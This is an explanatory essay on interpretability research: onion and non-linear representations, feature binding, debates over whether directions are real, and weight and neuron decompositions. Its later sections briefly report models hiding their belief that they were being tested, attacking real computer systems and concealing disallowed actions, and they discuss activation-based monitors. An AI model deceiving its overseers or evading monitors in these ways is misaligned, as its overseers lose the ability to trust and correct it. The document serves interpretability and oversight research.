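The circle and the counting curve both meet Olah's conditions, at least roughly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a code that doesn't meet them. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. GRUs are an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running state.

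In the smallest networks, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the length of its vector shows its position. Here is a simplified version with two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The first symbol has length 1 and the second has length 0.1:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| BB | (0, 1.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| AA | (1.1, 0) |

The four states lie on a straight line in the order shown. The second symbol alternates between B and A along the line, so no linear probe can separate the sequences that end in A from those that end in B. The network can still recover the second symbol by outputting the first, which dominates the state, then subtracting it and reading what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. The state is still a sum, but a longer vector means an earlier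 position rather than a stronger feature, which breaks the scaling condition.

They tested three explanations by trying to change one or more stored symbols and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. For the first two, they used a version of distributed alignment search to look for linear subspaces. For the third, they added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled to suit the position. The table shows the percentage of successful edits for different state sizes.

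| Explanation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The linear searches fail on the two smallest networks. The search method doesn't explain the failure, since it succeeded on small networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. Those networks can't peel off the layers of an onion and learned a linear code instead. A linear code for this task needs about 300 directions, one for each combination of symbol and position, while an onion needs 30.

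The onion edits also work on the largest networks, even though these networks have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the edit is flexible enough to imitate the linear code. A successful onion edit is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network uses an onion representation, and the failure of the linear edits is stronger evidence.

It isn't clear whether transformers use such codes. Csordás and colleagues suspect that they might, because large models also have to fit many features into a comparatively small space, but the researchers tested no transformers. Normalisation wouldn't prevent such codes, since it preserves the ratio between the onion's layers. But a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it has less need to pack a whole sequence into one vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation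 Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines how several attention heads write a token's position into the residual stream. The length of the vectors they write is only weakly related to position, with correlations of at most 0.31. The vectors instead trace a smooth curve in two dimensions, which is closer to the counting curve than to an onion.

### Whether pretrained language models use non-linear variables

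Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation for a causal variable. They count the weekday circles as linear features with several dimensions. Geiger had worked on the onion study, but its networks were small and trained for one task.

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a non-linear feature in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B because a learned non-linear map could control a behaviour when a linear map trained in the same way could not. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues got perfect scores with non-linear maps even on models with random weights, so beating a linear map isn't enough to show that the model learned a non-linear feature. They also found that as their models trained, simpler maps were enough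 for a perfect score. This suggests testing a fairly simple non-linear map on both a trained model and an untrained copy. If it works only on the trained model, it is more likely to have found something the model learned.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Patches of Nonlinearity* that linearly separable representations can interact non-linearly, which they think limits the linear representation hypothesis. They recorded the states of OLMo-2 models at the end of an instruction, such as one to say whether an animal can fly, and copied them into a run that contained only the animal's name. Linear boundaries could separate the states for different instructions, but copying the states from two layers together improved the ranking of the right answer by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each layer's states separately.

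The interaction isn't evidence that the model stores instructions non-linearly. The neuron with a threshold in the first section responded only to a double dose, even though it read an ordinary direction. One of their measures, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, would also exaggerate the effect, because it rises by only 0.09 when an answer moves from 100th to 10th place but by 0.9 when it moves from 10th to first. However, they found the same pattern in the answer's score, so the measure can't be the whole explanation.

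Neither paper clearly overturns what Geiger and colleagues said. Kim's result is the more direct challenge, and it needs the comparison with untrained models.

### Binding features to objects

Just as a plain sum can't record whether the duck or the capybara is on top, it can't record which colour goes with which shape. If a model represents "red square, blue circle" as

red + square + blue + circle,

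it has the same vector for "blue square, red circle". The model needs some way to bind each colour to its shape.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* surveys several ways to do this. One is to multiply each object's features by a matrix that depends on its place in the list:

A(red + square) + B(blue + circle).

Swapping the colours now changes the vector. If A and B are random rotations, A·red and B·red are nearly perpendicular, so a later layer can check separately whether the first and second objects are red. Attention heads could do something like this, because each multiplies what it copies by its own matrix. The code is still additive, and superposition can easily fit the extra directions, but "red" no longer has a single direction.

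A sparse autoencoder trained on such states would probably learn one latent for A·red and another for B·red. The paper calls these echo features. Someone who found and removed only the first would leave the second object red. Echoes could also explain why some probes are poor at steering. Suppose v is the direction for toxic content, and an attention head adds a copy, Av, to the following token. A probe trained on that token would find Av, but subtracting Av might have little effect if the model's next word depends mainly on v. This example is hypothetical, and the paper leaves open how often real models work this way.

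A transformer can avoid part of the problem by keeping each object at its own token, but it then has to find the right token later. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this with texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" They distinguish three ways to get to "Ann":

- by position, returning the name from the second clause because "pie" is there;
- by the word itself, looking for the name bound to "pie";
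- by a direct pointer to "Ann", which the model has retrieved at an earlier step.

The experiments used pairs of texts designed so that copying the last token's state from one to the other would give a different answer for each mechanism. In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A model that combined all three mechanisms agreed with the language models' next-word probabilities 95 per cent of the time. The pattern held in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

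Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole state, so their results show what information the model uses but not whether that information lies along a direction. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a more specific test for lists of two pairs. The test subtracts the average state for questions about the first pair, adds the average for questions about the second, and checks whether the model switches to the other pair's answer. The averages leave out the names used in the test. If the answer switches, the model has a direction for "first pair" or "second pair" that works for any names. The model would be using a linear direction, but a search for directions that track colours, foods or people would miss it.

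## Real parts of the computation or useful descriptions

Two researchers can agree on the results of every experiment on a direction and still disagree about whether it is real. Suppose a probe finds a direction for French, and patching along it changes the language of the model's answer. One researcher may call the direction a part of the model, while the other calls it a convenient summary of what the weights do. Barez and colleagues list this "ontology question" among the open problems of interpretability. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what it means for a direction to be "real".

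### A complete list of features

The most ambitious idea is that a model is built from features, much as a program is built from variables. Every activation is a sum of feature vectors, every layer computes new features from old ones, and a complete list of the features and their connections would describe the whole computation. Elhage and colleagues had something like this in mind when they hoped to show that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour. The idea is also a reason to train ever larger dictionaries, since a few billion latents might capture everything a model represents even if 34 million do not.

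This view assumes both the strong linear representation hypothesis and that each direction has one meaning. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts both assumptions, and he also doubts that a longer list is a better explanation. He cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and the man can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary with one latent for every text would be similar, because it could reproduce every activation without explaining any of them.

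Existing dictionaries are certainly not the complete list of features, because partly random dictionaries score too well on the same tests. But someone who believes a complete list exists can reply that sparse autoencoders are a poor way to find it. Smith has another argument that would apply even to a perfect method.

### Knowing how knights move

Smith takes this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. It goes roughly as follows:

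1. An explicit representation is an identifiable part of a system that stands for something, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a price.
2. Anything that plays legal chess must in some sense know how knights move.
3. Explicit representations can't do all the work. If a player finds a legal move by consulting a picture of the board in her head, she still has to find a legal move on that inner board, and a second inner picture would only postpone the problem.
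4. At some point, then, the player must simply move correctly, with nothing inside her that stands for the rule. Dennett calls this tacit representation.
5. A network could know how knights move in the same way, through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal moves.

Smith concludes that circuits may be more fundamental than features, and that features may be a residue some circuits leave behind. If so, even a complete list of features would omit some of what the model has learned. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep, some variable presumably records the decision, but the program may not store the reasons anywhere. Bacteria behave as if they had the goal of reproducing, without representing that goal anywhere.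 A model might likewise pursue a goal, or deceive people, without having a feature for it.

The regress in the third step shows that some knowledge has to be tacit, but not how much, or whether knowledge of deception is likely to be tacit. The Othello model may well have both tacit and explicit knowledge. Researchers found directions for the current player's discs, but none of their experiments required one for the rule that a move must trap an opposing disc. The model could follow that rule through the weights that connect the board to the legal moves alone.

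Even if much of a model's knowledge is tacit, circuits could still use linear directions to pass results to each other. Blocks communicate through the residual stream, so a circuit that computes knight moves has to write its result, such as "the knight can go to f3", in a form that later layers can read. That result could be explicit even if the rule for how knights move is not. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the vectors individual neurons write can steer a model about as well as trained methods do, so later layers do respond to single directions.

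This reply works well when one circuit finishes computing a result and another uses it. But ten layers could also pass along partial results that make sense only together, and an MLP block can respond to combinations that no single dot product measures. The reply also implies that the list is incomplete, since the rule itself isn't on it.

### Meaning as use

Smith suggests that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, adapting the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about words. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found latents that seemed to record whether a noun was singular or plural. But judging by the texts that most strongly activated them, many of these latents seemed to have narrower roles. On this view, a latent can mark a noun's number in one circuit and do something more specific in another, so neither description is its one true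 meaning.

A confusing component can also look simple once we examine what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases.

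Defining a direction's meaning by its use in a circuit makes it hard to know where to start, because researchers usually describe a circuit by naming the directions in it. And if a direction's meaning varied freely between circuits, a monitor that relied on one fixed label would often be wrong.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results suggest that fixed labels are often a reasonable start. However, they interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which averages over many prompts, so they could have missed differences between the circuits that use an output.

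### A variable in a causal model

Geiger and colleagues offer a more exact test. Roughly, a feature is real if the network implements an algorithm in which that feature is a variable. They illustrate this with the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two circles followed by two stars count as a match, and so do two different shapes followed by two other different shapes. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first two objects are the same, B₂ records whether the second two are, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

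In a small network they built by hand, each object is a 0 or a 1, and two hidden units compare the first pair:

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If the objects match, both units are 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1. Neither unit represents B₁ alone, but the two together do, because the objects are the same exactly when H₁ = H₂. If an experimenter sets the units to 1 and 0, the network continues as though the objects in the first pair were different. In a trained network, Geiger and his coauthors found no groups of neurons that represented the variables directly, but they did find the variables after rotating the activation space.

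Geiger and colleagues also say that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a trained network treats one pair of different objects as the same and so gives the wrong answer. We can say that its "same" variable misrepresents the pair only if we prefer a simpler, slightly less accurate algorithm as the description of the network. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair would describe the network perfectly, and under that description the variable is not in error. The same choice arises when someone says that a model's truth direction is wrong about a statement.

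The main objection to this test is that it may be too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, if we may redescribe the network's states however we like. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a second circuit solves the matching task differently. It computes D₁, which records whether the first pair is the same, and D₂, which is the final answer, worked out directly from all four objects. It outputs D₂ and never uses D₁. We can still define

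B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise,

and both variables will always have the values that the original algorithm requires. But to change B₁ to "different", we have to set D₁ to 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with "answer yes if the second pair is different". The experimenter then supplies a step that the circuit doesn't contain.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit implements the algorithm, because every what-if question about the algorithm has a matching intervention on the circuit. Many people would disagree. But Geiger and colleagues don't think this explains much, because they think a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new situations. For example, a child who has learned the general algorithm should be able to do the task with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables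 found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as a question about a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

This answer is sensible, but it makes the choice of variables depend on what we want to predict, so causal structure alone no longer determines which features matter. The predictions also have to be hard to get right, because parasite features passed tests on new words too.

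### Directions as instruments

If we judge variables by how well they help us predict, we could set aside whether they are real. Dennett argued that it can be useful to treat a system as if it had explicit representations, even if it works in some other way. For example, we can predict a calculator's answers by assuming it does arithmetic, without knowing how its circuits store numbers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a practical version of this attitude. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain that they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring their progress empirically. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends tasks that can be tested on today's models and serve as proxies for important safety problems. By this standard, a simple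 difference in means is better than an elaborate dictionary if only the simple method solves the problem.

A useful direction can stop working when conditions change, and we can't tell from its past scores when that will happen. The lie-detecting probes that seemed to track obedience, for example, did well on their original data. If we know which mechanism a direction belongs to, we have some reason beyond its past scores to expect it to keep working as long as the model uses that mechanism.

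*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such claims more reliable. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses didn't correct for the number of comparisons, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, reporting its uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

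An instrumentalist can accept all of this, because it lets her reject a bad explanation without deciding what is real. But we can't use statistics to choose between two explanations that fit every measurement equally well. The ten character-count features and the single curve are nearly such a pair, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help much.

### Dividing up the weights

All of these views are compatible with looking for features in activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues for dividing up the weights instead, because training builds a network's mechanisms into its weights, and the weights together do everything the network does. The method treats all the weights as one vector and writes it as a sum of vectors called parameter components. A component can span multiple neurons and layers, and it can handle a multidimensional feature, such as the circle of weekdays.

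*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls components the network's mechanisms if they add up to the original weights, each input needs as few of them as possible, and each is as simple as possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues add a stricter test. Wholly or partly removing any combination of the components that an input doesn't need must not damage the output. Their method searches for the most harmful combination instead of sampling combinations at random.

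To save memory, they split each weight matrix separately:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix acts on an activation h, each piece contributes (vᵢ · h) uᵢ, so it has a detecting direction, vᵢ, and a producing direction, uᵢ, which may differ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, to allow for superposition. This approach still uses directions, but it counts them as real parts only if they belong to a piece of the weights that is necessary on some inputs but not on others.

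The removal test should also prevent the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. Suppose a piece of the weights responds to red, and a decomposition replaces it with one copy for red squares and another for red circles. Each copy would need the full strength of the original to work alone. But then the output would double whenever both copies were present, and the copies would not add up to the original weights.

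Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced less splitting than transcoders and could separate attention behaviours that were spread over several heads. For instance, one piece of the query weights responds to some forms of verbs like "is" and, together with a piece of the key weights, detects "it" followed by such a verb. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

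The edit is useful evidence because it shows that Bushnaq and colleagues understood this part of the model well enough to change it predictably. But Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times as large as this model, and the conditions alone don't guarantee a unique decomposition. They also note that calling the components the "ground truth" assumes that such mechanisms exist in networks more complicated than toy models.

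### Using the neurons directly

The simplest alternative is to treat the MLP neurons as the real parts, which requires no second network to find them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the evidence for superposition. He and Olah had found that a car feature in an image model seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

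He also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that these estimates depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement. They measured the model's preference for the correct verb, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to preserve almost the whole preference,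 and setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. Circuits made from sparse-autoencoder latents were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP block's output. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, which in theory has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

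This is good evidence that neurons are a practical unit for tracing computations, but it doesn't rule out real directions. The 200 neurons might together write a single direction for "plural" to the residual stream. Each neuron would then be a real part of the mechanism without being the whole feature.

Results on ordinary text may also miss neurons that matter only occasionally. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. A small average increase in loss can't show that the weak activations are unimportant in those situations.

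### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that explaining models completely was no longer its main aim. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and describing models at other levels of abstraction. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

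*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped auditors find cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method doesn't require a separate direction for each concept. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so a useful description may not name the variables the model computes.

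Lindsey's reasons for the new priorities are mostly about urgency, rather than doubt that features are real. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and researchers need to find out why. These would be good reasons to change course even if every model did have a complete list of features.

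The difficulty of a full account is a reason to doubt that current methods will soon produce a complete list of features. It is only weak evidence that no such list exists, and it hardly affects the case for individual features that have passed causal tests.

The question also matters for some of the new work. A monitor can be useful if it detects anything that reliably accompanies bad behaviour, whether or not the model uses it. But to explain why a model attacked a real system, investigators have to know which internal states influenced its decision, and a description can fit the activations without identifying those states.
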